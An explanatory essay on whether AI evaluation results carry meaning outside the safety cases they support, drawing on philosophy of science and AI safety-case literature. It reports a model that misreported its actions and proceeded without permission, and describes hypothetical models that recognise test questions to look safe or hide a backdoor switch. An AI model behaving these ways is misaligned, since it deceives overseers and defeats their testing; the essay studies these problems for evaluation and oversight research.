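# Do AI evaluation results mean anything outside the safety case they support?

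## What are evaluations and safety cases, and what is in dispute?

A model evaluation is a test that records what a trained AI model does on chosen tasks under stated conditions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Developers of the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier systems, run evaluations before release, and since 2024 some have promised or begun to write safety cases that draw on the results. People can disagree about whether a result must have a place in a safety case before anyone can say what it means, or whether it can be knowledge about the model even if nobody ever writes a safety case.

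### What an evaluation records

The headline result of an evaluation is often a single number that summarizes a longer record. The testers choose the tasks, write the prompts, and decide which tools the AI model may use (such as a web browser or a place to run code), how many attempts it gets, and what counts as success. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same. For example, a model that solves a certain puzzle on one try in twenty will nearly always fail if it gets a single attempt, but it will pass about 40% of the time if it gets ten independent attempts and needs only one success. Readers therefore can't use a report that a model failed a test unless they also know how the test was run.

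Testers use capability tests to find out whether an AI model can do something. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example of testing whether a chatbot can correctly describe what makes a pathogen virulent, or how to run a particular virology experiment. A benchmark is a standardized capability test with fixed questions, so testers can compare one model with another or with its predecessor.

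Other tests look at behavioural tendencies, meaning what an AI model is inclined to do rather than what it is able to do. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after tests of this kind. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. According to that report, the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

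Uplift studies measure how much an AI model helps people. Testers give some participants access to the model and withhold it from others, then compare how well the two groups do. These trials come closest to the question that worries policymakers, but their results are noisy. CSET cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND on planning for biological attacks, in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model. That finding is about the AI models of the time, but noise is a problem for any trial with human subjects.

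To test whether an AI model could help make a bioweapon, testers use a proxy task, which stands in for one that is dangerous or impractical to test. CSET warns that many of the available measures are proxies and therefore imperfect measures of risk. A model might pass the proxy task but be of no use to an attacker because the same information is easy to find online. It might also fail the task and still be dangerous in a way the testers did not think of.

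An AI model may also fail a test because the testers did not try hard enough to draw out its full capability. This effort, called elicitation, ranges from rewording a prompt to fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the task being tested. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) treat supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked demonstrations, as the gold standard. If the model still cannot do the task afterwards, they count this as strong evidence that it is incapable, at least with the strategies the demonstrations covered. They consider failure after reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) weaker evidence.

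### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four components of a safety case: the objectives the system has to meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The burden of proof lies with the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

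Engineers often set out the reasoning in a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. *Safety cases*, a 2026 guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the example that reactor fuel will contain its fission products both in normal operation and in the faults that the designers anticipate. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to AI, where a claim might be that an AI model cannot perform some harmful task.

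The following example is invented. A developer wants to offer an AI model to the public as an assistant. The worry is that the model could break into a company's computer network without human help. The testers cannot test this on a real company, so they give the model a proxy task. They build a replica of an office network, supply intrusion tools, and ask the model to fetch a file from a protected server. The model fails all 60 attempts, and the developer cites the result as evidence that the assistant is safe to release. The example leaves open how much elicitation the testers did, because the strength of that evidence depends heavily on it.

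| Part of the safety case | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Public release of the assistant does not raise the risk of serious network intrusions above the developer's limit. |
| Subclaims | The AI model cannot break into a company network without human help. It will stay unable to for as long as this version is on offer. |
| Argument for the first subclaim | The replica is no harder to break into than a real network, so an AI model that cannot get through the replica cannot get through the real thing. |
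| Evidence | The record of the test: 60 attempts, no successes, with the prompts, tools and scoring rule. |
| Defeater | Many real companies run old software with known holes, and the replica had none. |

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. The defeater in the table casts doubt on the step, because the 60 failures happened as recorded but no longer support the developer's claim. A bug in the scoring program that logged successes as failures would cast doubt on the evidence. News that a user had got the same AI model to break into a real network would cast doubt on the claim itself, and defending the replica would not remove that doubt.

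The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published framework for AI that cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Without that argument, a reader cannot tell which assumptions the claim depends on, and so cannot look for reasons to doubt them.

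The developer in the example is making an inability argument, claiming that the system is safe because it is not capable of causing the harm in question. Clymer and colleagues set out what such an argument needs.

1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has worked out the strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them could not carry out those strategies either.
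3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning is a reliable way to bring the relevant capability out.
5. The system will stay incapable throughout its deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and AI systems it stands in for.

Clymer and colleagues expect problems with the last premise, because users can wrap an AI model in supporting software that the red team never tried. The 60 failures bear directly on only the third premise, and even there they aren't enough to establish it if the testers did no fine-tuning. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly says that trusting any failed search for danger requires a positive argument that the searchers were capable and had a real incentive to succeed.

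### From nuclear power to frontier AI

Safety cases come from the British nuclear industry. Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959 after a fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, and revised it in 1965. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the requirement to produce a safety case to this legislation. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform explosion of 1988, and the railways in 1994. These industries adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit, not because anyone had shown that safety cases work. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation built on safety cases does better than regulation without them, and they note that aircraft certification, which has an excellent record, does not require them.

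Frontier AI researchers took up the idea in 2024, when Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues each published a framework and AISI ran a research programme. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote versions of the idea into their safety policies. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes.

A nuclear safety case begins at the design stage and follows the plant until decommissioning, with test data as one item among many. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety-assurance field, complain that AI developers mostly start their safety case once the system exists, and argue that it is safe because testers could not find anything wrong with it. They point out that nobody considers an aircraft safe merely because it did not crash in testing. The difference is partly due to the technology, because, as Lee and colleagues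 explain, developers discover what an AI model can do after training it, whereas engineers specify what a control system will do before they build it. An AI safety case therefore depends far more on evaluation results than a nuclear one does on tests, so it matters more how people interpret them.

### The two readings

The case-dependent reading holds that an evaluation result should be interpreted only through the safety case it supports. On this view, zero successes in 60 attempts is information about danger only once somebody has argued that the replica resembles real networks, that the testers made a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities, and that the release will take a certain form. People make and defend those arguments in the safety case.

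On the independent reading, a result can be knowledge about an AI model's behaviour regardless of any safety case that uses it. The testers in the example have learned that this AI model, with these prompts and tools, did not get through this network in 60 tries. They would have learned this even if the developer had then cancelled the release and never written a safety case.

Buhl and colleagues give some support to the first reading. They insist that a safety case is more than a collection of relevant information, because it has to explain why the information gives enough assurance. But this claim is about what safety cases add, and it doesn't imply that the information has no meaning without them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, gives support to the opposite view. He thinks safety cases for frontier AI have bad effects on how people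 reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Still, Greenblatt's advice makes sense only if people can learn something from evidence before it is part of a safety case.

Both sides can agree that a bare number is useless and that a result needs its context. They disagree about whether that context has to be a safety case or whether a careful description of the test is enough. For example, the same 60 failures could appear in two documents. One contains the inability argument for public release. The other covers use inside the company only and makes what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, which relies on restrictions around the system, such as monitoring. Someone who holds the independent reading would see one finding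 put to two uses. Someone who holds the case-dependent reading would see two interpretations with nothing neutral in common, or at least nothing worth calling a finding about the AI model.

In this field, "independent" also commonly means that the people who run a test do not answer to the developer, which is a separate matter from the one in dispute here. That kind of independence was much in the news in late 2026. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) described the heads of both companies calling for independent tests before release. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarised a later proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside bodies, with independent assessors working inside the companies. But an outside laboratory could run the 60 attempts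 and report them only to support the developer's safety case, or the developer's own staff could run them and publish the record without a safety case. On either reading, who ran the test affects how far to trust the record.

### Meaning, support and sufficiency

Arguments about evaluation results tend to mix up three questions. One is what a result means, or which statement about the AI model or the world it is evidence for. In the example, the result could be evidence that the model failed this task under these conditions, that it cannot do this task, or that it cannot break into company networks. Getting from the first statement to the second depends on elicitation, or how well the testers drew out the model's abilities. Getting from the second to the third depends on how good a proxy the task is for breaking into a real network.

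A statement's meaning doesn't depend on how strongly the result supports it. Sixty failures support "it cannot do this task" better than six would, and better still if the testers tried hard to elicit a success.

Whether the support is enough for a decision depends on things that no evaluation measures, above all how bad the harm would be and how much risk the people deciding will accept. Clymer and colleagues give an illustrative limit of 0.1% on the probability of catastrophe over the deployment period. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case uses a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least a thousand people. Evidence that easily meets a loose limit may fall far short of a strict one. Evidence can also be enough at one stage but not at the next. OpenAI, for example, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and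 another before public release.

The case-dependent reading is an answer to the question about meaning. Some of its appeal may come from the question about decisions, since it is hard to see how anyone could decide without roughly the kind of argument a safety case contains. A critic could well be right that 60 failures are too few to justify releasing the assistant, and the testers could still have learned something about the AI model.

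## What does philosophy of science say about models and theories?

The case-dependent reading resembles the old idea that scientists can learn from an observation only in light of a theory. If the resemblance holds, a safety case plays roughly the same role for an evaluation as a theory does for an experiment or a scientific model. But philosophers disagree about how theories, scientific models and experiments are related, and several of their positions are hard to reconcile with the view that results should be interpreted only through a theory.

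A scientific model is a representation, such as a set of equations for a gas or a scale replica of a ship, that scientists use to reason about something else. Scientists also use "model" to mean a theory (the "standard model" of particle physics) or a speculation ("it's just a model"). Frigg (2023), in *Models and Theories*, sets these uses aside before asking how models and theories are related.

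### Sentences or structures

On the syntactic view, which Frigg calls the linguistic view, a theory is a set of sentences, made up of axioms and everything that follows from them by logic. The sentences are strings of symbols until somebody interprets them, and a model in the logician's sense is an interpretation that makes them all true. *A Comparison of the Meaning and Uses of Models in Mathematics* (Suppes, 1960) opens with the logician Alfred Tarski's version of this definition. For example, the axioms of group theory, a branch of mathematics, describe a set of things and an operation that combines any two of them. Among other things, the axioms require that any combination can be undone by a further one. The whole numbers with addition satisfy the axioms (adding −3 undoes adding 3), so they are a model of the theory.

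A theory in physics or psychology also has to be connected to what people can observe. Defenders of the syntactic view proposed rules that link theoretical words, such as "electron", to observable results, such as a reading on a dial. The philosopher Demetris Portides reports that the focus on syntax made it hard to characterise theoretical terms, and so to explain how theories relate to experiment.

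On the semantic view, a theory is a family of models, and sentences are just one way of specifying that family. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is the collection of all possible arrangements of bodies that move as Newton's laws require. A physicist who applies it to the solar system claims that the sun and planets closely resemble one member of the collection. According to Portides, this view was partly a reaction to an older account of how theories relate to experiments, which left out models.

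On either view, something counts as a model of a theory only if there is such a theory, but this restricts only the use of the label "model". The integers under addition are a model of group theory, and people added correctly for thousands of years before any mathematician wrote down the axioms of a group.

### Superconductors without a theory

Nancy Cartwright, Towfic Shomar and Mauricio Suárez objected in *The Tool‐Box of Science* (1995) that physicists often do not get their models from theory. Their example is Fritz and Heinz London's 1935 account of superconductivity. Potters goes through the derivation step by step in *Stabilization of Phenomenon and Meaning*.

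A superconductor is a material that carries electric current with almost no resistance below a very low temperature. The current continues even when no electric field drives it. Physicists in the early 1930s therefore supposed that a field changes the current rather than sustaining it, and wrote

Λ dJ/dt = E

where E is the electric field, J is the density of the current, and Λ is a constant that depends on the material. When there is no field the current stays the same, which is what experimenters saw.

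The Londons combined this equation with Maxwell's equations, the general theory of electricity and magnetism. The result was an equation for the magnetic field H inside the material:

Λc²∇²(H − H₀) = H − H₀

Here c is the speed of light, H₀ is the magnetic field before the material cooled, and ∇² measures how the field varies from place to place. According to this equation, H can differ from H₀ only in a surface layer about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, and the field deeper inside stays at H₀.

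But in 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld had found that the field does not stay. A metal expels it on becoming superconducting. The Londons concluded that the old equation allowed too many possibilities. They set H₀ to zero and took what was left as a fundamental law:

Λc²∇²H = H

Under this law, the field shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 over each distance c√Λ inwards from the surface, so the interior has almost no field. The Londons then rewrote the law as an equation that relates the current to the magnetic field instead of the electric field.

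Cartwright and her colleagues argue that a physicist guided by theory would have either added a correction that electromagnetic theory gave some reason for, or found and revised a faulty physical assumption in the derivation. The Londons did neither, and dropped H₀ because of the experimental evidence against it. Their model still uses theory, since the whole calculation relies on Maxwell's equations, but the decisive step did not come from those equations. Physicists had no generally accepted microscopic explanation of superconductivity until 1957, but in the meantime they could calculate with the Londons' equations.

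Steven French, James Ladyman, Otávio Bueno and Newton da Costa deny that the episode counts against a theory-driven view. Suárez and Cartwright (2007), in *Theories*, reply that these critics never applied their own version of the semantic view to the London case. Potters thinks both sides wrongly assume that the Meissner result and the meaning of the new equations were settled in 1935, when physicists were still debating both. If he is right, the example is weaker evidence for a clean separation between models and theory, though it still doesn't look like a deduction from theory.

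Fluid dynamics has a similar story. Ludwig Prandtl had the general equations of viscous flow, the Navier–Stokes equations, but could not solve them for fast flow past a solid body. He divided the fluid into a thin layer near the surface, where friction matters, and a remainder where he could neglect it. *Applying models in fluid dynamics* (2006) argues that this physical picture was decisive because it made an approximate solution possible, and that Prandtl did much more than derive a special case.

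In *Models as mediating instruments*, Morgan and Morrison (2010, first published 1999) treat scientific models as instruments for learning about both theories and the world. They think models can serve this purpose because models are partly independent of both. For example, an engineer can test a model bridge in a wind tunnel and learn something she had not learned from the theory of air flow or from looking at the real bridge.

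### From records to findings

Patrick Suppes, a founder of the semantic view, thought that philosophers oversimplified how theory connects to observation. His *Models of Data* (1962) describes a psychology experiment with 600 trials. On each trial, a person presses one of two keys, and then a light comes on above one of the keys. According to the theory under test, each light above a key moves the probability of pressing that key next time a fixed fraction θ of the way towards certainty. If the probability of pressing a key is 0.5 and θ is 0.1, a light above that key raises the probability to 0.55, and a light above the other key lowers it to 0.45.

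The theory's models contain infinitely long sequences of trials and the number θ, which nobody can observe. The experimenter has perhaps 40 people with 600 trials each. Suppes therefore puts several levels between the theory and the laboratory. At the bottom are conditions that experimenters control without formalising them, such as loud noises and bad smells. Next comes the design of the experiment, including the random assignment of people to groups. Above that is a model of the data, a tidied record that has passed statistical tests. These tests check whether the lights came on at the intended rate for every person, whether the rate stayed constant over the trials, and whether it depended on earlier lights and key presses when it should not have.

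Suppes emphasizes that these tests show only whether the experiment was well run, not whether the learning theory is true, so someone who rejects the theory can still carry them out. In his account, the theory does have some influence on the record, because a model of the data includes only those features of the experiment that have a counterpart in the theory. It would include presses and lights, for example, but not the phases of the moon.

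The same division appears in the invented network test from the previous section, in which an AI model tried 60 times to fetch a file from a replica of an office network and failed each time. The testers scored whether the model retrieved the file, rather than how long its messages were, because the worry was about intrusions. But a reader doesn't need the safety case to check whether all 60 attempts used the same prompts or whether the scoring program worked.

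James Bogen and James Woodward drew a related distinction in *Saving the Phenomena* (1988). Data are particular records, such as a series of thermometer readings, and are affected by the instrument and the conditions at the time. Phenomena are the stable features of the world that data are evidence for, such as the fact that lead melts at about 327°C. Scientists use theories to explain phenomena rather than individual readings, such as one of 326.8°C. To infer the melting point from the readings, an experimenter has to know about thermometers and sources of error, but need not know why lead melts at that temperature.

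In the network test, the 60 transcripts are the data. The phenomenon might be that this AI model, with these prompts and tools, succeeds less than one time in twenty on this replica. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success, a system that succeeded 4.9% of the time would fail all 60 attempts in only about one series in twenty, so the testers can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. They have to defend these two assumptions, much as Suppes's experimenter had to check the lights, but they do not have to explain why the AI model fails.

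### Background theory and groups of hypotheses

The claim that observation is theory-laden challenges all this. It holds that what scientists observe depends on the theories they already hold. Norwood Russell Hanson and Thomas Kuhn made the claim famous around 1960. Half a century earlier, the physicist Pierre Duhem had described a visitor to a laboratory who sees an iron bar swing and a band of light move along a scale. The experimenter, looking at the same things, would say he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil, which nobody could report without knowing some electrical theory.

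The makers of AI tests rely on theory too. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that theoretical assumptions enter throughout the design of a benchmark. If designers reward answers for resembling a reference set, they measure a capability only as one theory defines it, and the score cannot show whether the system has the capability in any fuller sense. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) argues similarly that every statistical estimate of error depends on assumptions that nobody can fully justify by testing, because data alone do not determine any conclusion. The 4.9% above also depends on such assumptions.

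These arguments show that a result depends on some theory, but not that it depends on the theory under test. Duhem's experimenter uses the theory of electrical circuits to measure the coil, and can then use the measurement to test an unrelated hypothesis about the metal. The testers in the network example similarly draw on what they know about servers, scoring software and statistics. The developer's safety case may cite that knowledge, but so may other safety cases and ordinary research papers.

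Duhem's better-known point, that experiments test hypotheses in groups, supports the case-dependent reading more strongly. A hypothesis predicts nothing until a scientist combines it with assumptions about instruments and conditions. If the prediction fails, logic shows only that something in the group is false. Suppose the developer releases the assistant and a user gets it to break into a company's network, which the safety case implied would not happen. The mistake could be assuming that the replica resembled real networks, that the testers had elicited the assistant's full abilities, or that the released version would behave like the tested one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and justify assumptions like these.

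Duhem's problem is a good reason to consult the safety case, where the developer is supposed to write such assumptions down. Physicists can limit the problem, however, and *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018) describes two ways they did so in their search for the Higgs boson, a particle they found in 2012. They tested the supporting assumptions separately and under several conditions, and tested some of the assumptions before anyone had built the collider. They also used the same supporting assumptions for the rival hypotheses, so the assumptions could not explain a difference between the hypotheses. AI testers can borrow the approach, for example by asking a human expert to fetch the file from the replica. If the expert succeeds and the scoring program logs a success, a broken server or a fault in that program becomes a much less likely explanation of the 60 failures.

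Ian Hacking went further in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), where he argued that experimenters can work without a theory of the thing they are investigating, though they still bring some ideas to it. They often establish an effect long before anybody can explain it. Robert Brown studied the jittering of tiny particles in water in 1827, and Albert Einstein explained it in terms of molecules in 1905. Testers might likewise discover that an AI model reliably gives up when a server requires a second password, even if no safety case predicted this or could use it. That would be a small but real discovery about the model, though it would fall far short of showing whether the model is dangerous.

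### Adequacy for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, proposes that scientists ask whether a scientific model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than try to confirm the model as a whole. Scientists usually know their models are false in some respects, because they simplify on purpose, so it makes little sense to confirm a whole model. It can also be dangerous, since people who hear that observations have "confirmed the model" may then trust results that its simplifications make unreliable.

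She defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, even if its user would often fail on similar occasions. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a computer model of the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict, 48 hours ahead, whether the water will exceed hazardous levels at certain places on the coast. The model may be adequate for these forecasters, using their methods in today's climate, but not for other users or in a different climate. Adequacy depends jointly on the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal.

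Parker intends these definitions for tools in general, so they apply to a replica network. The replica may be adequate for finding out which of two AI models is better at intrusion but inadequate for showing that either is safe to release. If so, whether a test is good depends on what it is for, which gives the case-dependent reading some support.

But a purpose doesn't have to come from a safety case. Parker observes that even when people have a practical goal, they usually want the model to help them find something out. In a study of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, the ultimate goal was flood protection and a supply of fresh water, and people used the model to predict roughly how different policies would affect the water. In the network example, the ultimate goal is a decision about release, and the developer uses the test to find out whether the AI model can get through the replica.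 A researcher who isn't deciding about a release might want to know the same thing. Parker also points out that a tool can be adequate for a type of use that never occurs. So on her account, the replica could be a good way to measure intrusion skill even if the developer never wrote the safety case.

### Three ways to apply this to AI

Comparing a safety case to a theory is an analogy, and the philosophers above were not writing about AI safety cases. Work on AI evaluation has taken up related ideas. *The Evaluation Trap* is concerned with the implicit theory of a capability in a benchmark's design. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats benchmarks as measuring instruments, like psychological and educational tests, which raises the question of construct validity, or whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluations should rest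 on an explicit theory of capability, and criticizes people for reusing benchmark scores in claims about safety or progress without revisiting the assumptions behind them.

There are at least three candidates for the part of the scientific model.

| Scientific model | What it is a model of | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation | The safety case, which plays the part of the theory | Case-dependent |
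| The test environment | The deployment | Neither outright: a result needs a target and a purpose, and a safety case is one place to find them |
| A description of how the AI model behaved under stated conditions | The AI model's behaviour | Independent |

In logic, a model of a theory makes every sentence of that theory true. This definition creates a problem for treating the evaluation as a model of the safety case. If the AI model had fetched the file on its thirtieth attempt, the evaluation would have made a sentence of the safety case false, so it would not have been a model of the case. Yet that is the result people would most want to hear about, and they would easily understand it.

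A defender could instead appeal to what Suppes calls a possible realization, which has the right kind of structure for a theory whether or not it satisfies the axioms. The safety case would then supply terms such as "attempt" and "success", and the results would show whether its claims hold. But the testers can define those terms in a test report. Suppes also describes the dependence as running in the opposite direction, with a theory getting its empirical meaning through connections with lower-level theories, nearer the data. If a safety case were like a theory in this respect, it would depend on the evaluation for its empirical meaning.

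Treating the test environment as a model of deployment is closer to how developers reason. The developer in the example, for instance, compares the replica with a real network. How much evidence the 60 failures provide then depends on which real networks we are asking about.

This comparison requires a description of the deployment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind's paper covers "internal deployment" but gives few details about which teams would use the AI model or for what. It is also unclear whether "AI model" means the language model alone or includes the tools, memory and software around it. The reviewers recommend that developers fill this gap by providing "system models", which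 are abstract representations of the system and its surroundings. A safety case is an obvious place for system models, but a deployment plan could also include them.

A description of behaviour is the most modest candidate, and the closest to Suppes's models of data and to Bogen and Woodward's phenomena. "It fails at least 95% of the time on this replica, with these tools" represents what the AI model does and leaves out nearly everything else. Anyone with access to the AI model and the replica can check it by repeating the test. The description is so narrow that it doesn't depend on a safety case. To extend it to other networks or more skilful users, we have to assume that the behaviour carries over. *The Evaluation Trap* takes the word "transferability" from Cartwright for the similar step from a benchmark score to a broader capability. The reasons for such a step could come from a safety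 case or from a more general understanding of how AI models behave.

### Is a safety case like a theory?

A theory explains a domain. Newtonian mechanics covers both cannonballs and planets, and people use it to predict the motion of things Newton never knew about. A safety case, by contrast, is an argument for a decision about one system in one setting, so it may no longer apply if the developer retrains the AI model or gives it new tools.

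Unlike a theory, a safety case also depends on a limit on acceptable risk. If a regulator tightens that limit, the safety case may fail, but the meaning of the 60 failures does not change. The analogy with a theory holds for the assumptions about elicitation and the replica, because when a prediction is wrong, it is rarely obvious which assumption is at fault, as Duhem argued about experiments in physics.

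Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop a safety-case method called Assurance 2.0, uses the vocabulary differently. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), he describes a safety case as a model in which people record their understanding of a system and of the decision they face. We can then ask whether the safety case is adequate for its purpose, as Parker asks of a storm-surge model.

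In Assurance 2.0, a "theory" is a component for building safety cases. It is a self-contained description of an assurance technique, together with the argument for relying on it. For example, a hypothetical theory of fine-tuning tests would explain how to do the training, why an AI model that still fails afterwards probably lacks the capability, and when that inference doesn't hold. Authors could reuse the theory across safety cases by filling in the details of each system. Bloomfield wants reviewers to focus on understanding the theories and checking that they apply, and calls the rest "knitting".

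The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found that it cited no ready-made theories of this kind but relied on several unstated ones. One, which they labelled Theory 1, holds that an AI system with goals its developers did not intend could cause severe harm in the deployment only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. This is more like a scientific hypothesis than a description of a technique, and the reviewers tested it by looking for counterexamples. But it is much narrower than a theory of a whole domain, since it concerns one route to harm in one deployment.

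Because theories can be reused, it is less plausible that an evaluation result means nothing until a safety case is complete. Suppose two developers apply the same theory of fine-tuning tests in safety cases with different risk limits, and an academic applies it in a paper unrelated to any release. If the theory is sound and its conditions hold, all three can conclude from the same test failures that the AI model probably lacks the capability, even if they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

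## Why read results only through the safety case?

A test covers very little of what an AI model might do after release, and the best argument for the case-dependent reading starts from that fact. In the invented network test, the AI model made only 60 attempts, all on one replica. Once the developer releases the assistant, users may send it millions of prompts, give it tools the testers never tried, and point it at networks nobody has copied. The argument goes like this:

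1. A test records what an AI model did in a small number of cases.
2. A claim about safety concerns cases that nobody has observed, most of them in the future.
3. What happened in the observed cases doesn't logically imply anything about the others, so people need further assumptions to connect them.
4. Which assumptions they need depends on what harm they fear, who might cause it, and how the developer will release the AI model.
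5. The safety case is where the developer states and defends those assumptions.
6. People should therefore interpret the result only through the safety case.

The argument's premises are hard to dispute, but its conclusion doesn't quite follow, because people could state and defend the same assumptions outside a safety case. It is still a good argument against publishing a score and leaving readers to guess what it implies about danger. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane similarly held that examiners have to justify their interpretation of a score.

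### Declaring the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart describe how developers evaluate an existing AI model. Evaluators identify ways the model could cause harm, called threat vectors. They design proxy tasks to estimate whether the model could exploit these, then try to get it to do the tasks. If it can, the developer responds, for example by holding back the release. If it can't, developers tend to assume, often without saying so, that the model is unlikely to be dangerous.

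That last step needs at least three assumptions. The first is that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant threats. If they test only for network intrusion, they won't find out that a system is good at fraud. The second is that the proxy tasks are valid, meaning that any system able to do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. An AI model that can't get past the replica's defences might still get past the real ones by talking an employee into revealing a password, which it can't do in the replica because there are no employees. The third is that the elicitation was adequate, so that the failures reflect the model's limits rather than the evaluators'.

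How hard these assumptions are to justify depends on where the danger comes from. If the worry is human misuse, evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. The developer can give them an advantage, for example by letting them fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. If the worry is an AI system acting on its own, there are no human attackers to outdo, and the system might notice threats that people miss or use abilities that the evaluators failed to draw out. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart considered it unclear how anyone could justify assuming full elicitation in that situation.

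Developers also use tests to forecast what later AI models will do. They look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop if they find any. This adds the assumptions that the precursors come first and that the gap is long enough for someone to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart found no rigorous way to justify either assumption.

They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justifications for outside experts to review, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They say it is not appropriate to infer anything about an AI model's capabilities beyond the specific tests until the developer has justified the assumptions.

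This rule is close to the case-dependent reading but weaker, because it still lets people know the results of the specific tests. Barnett and Thiergart also say that evaluations can provide useful information about capabilities, and that developers should probably run them even when they can't justify the assumptions. Someone who believed a result has no meaning outside a safety case would have no reason to say either of these things.

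The rule matters most when an AI model fails a test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a success shows that a system can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't show that it can do no more. The paper gives the example of CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data outside the memory a program has set aside for it. Researchers on Project Naptime then put different software around the same model, and it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. A safety case that treated 5% as the limit of the model's ability would have been badly wrong, even though 5% was an accurate record of what the model did with the original software.

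### Two AI models that testers would misjudge

Suppose testers have 500 questions that test an AI model for dangerous knowledge of biology, and they see only the questions and the model's answers. This is called black-box testing, because the testers don't look inside the model.

An AI model that is just a look-up table, with one stored answer for each of the 500 questions, would get a perfect score. The testers would conclude that it had dangerous knowledge, but it couldn't answer a 501st question. Another AI model could recognise the 500 questions and pass them to a harmless component that answers as a safe model would, but answer every other question with its full, dangerous ability. The testers would conclude that it was safe. In both cases, the model gives exactly the same answers on the test as the kind of model the testers mistake it for.

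Neither AI model is realistic, and we would all dismiss the look-up table. But we would do so because of our beliefs about how developers train AI models, which we can't get from the 500 answers. People with different beliefs about training may interpret the same answers differently, and more testing of the same kind won't necessarily make them agree. The claim that AI models usually behave outside a test much as they do in it is based on earlier tests, so it depends on the assumption that the next situation will resemble the previous ones.

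Evaluation results don't logically guarantee how an AI model will behave later, but that alone doesn't make them meaningless outside a safety case, because every measurement has the same limitation. Past thermometer readings don't logically guarantee that lead will melt at the same temperature tomorrow, yet nobody thinks they are meaningless outside an official document. The worry is more serious for AI because an AI model, unlike lead, may respond to signs that somebody is testing it.

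Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a mathematical version. He considers an AI model with a hidden switch. It behaves exactly like a safe AI model unless an input trips the switch. Let ε be the fraction of test inputs that trip it, δ the larger fraction of inputs that trip it after release, and L the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs that trip it and inputs that don't. The testers draw m inputs at random and estimate the risk after release. Whatever method they use, for either the safe AI model or the dangerous one their estimate will be wrong on average by at least

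(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The last factor is the probability that none of the m inputs trips the switch, in which case both AI models leave the same record. Suppose that one test input in a thousand trips the switch, that one input in ten does so after release, and that L is 1. The true risk is then either zero or 10%. With 60 test inputs, there is a 94% chance that nothing trips the switch, and the average error is at least 2.4 percentage points. The testers would need about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of tripping the switch at least once.

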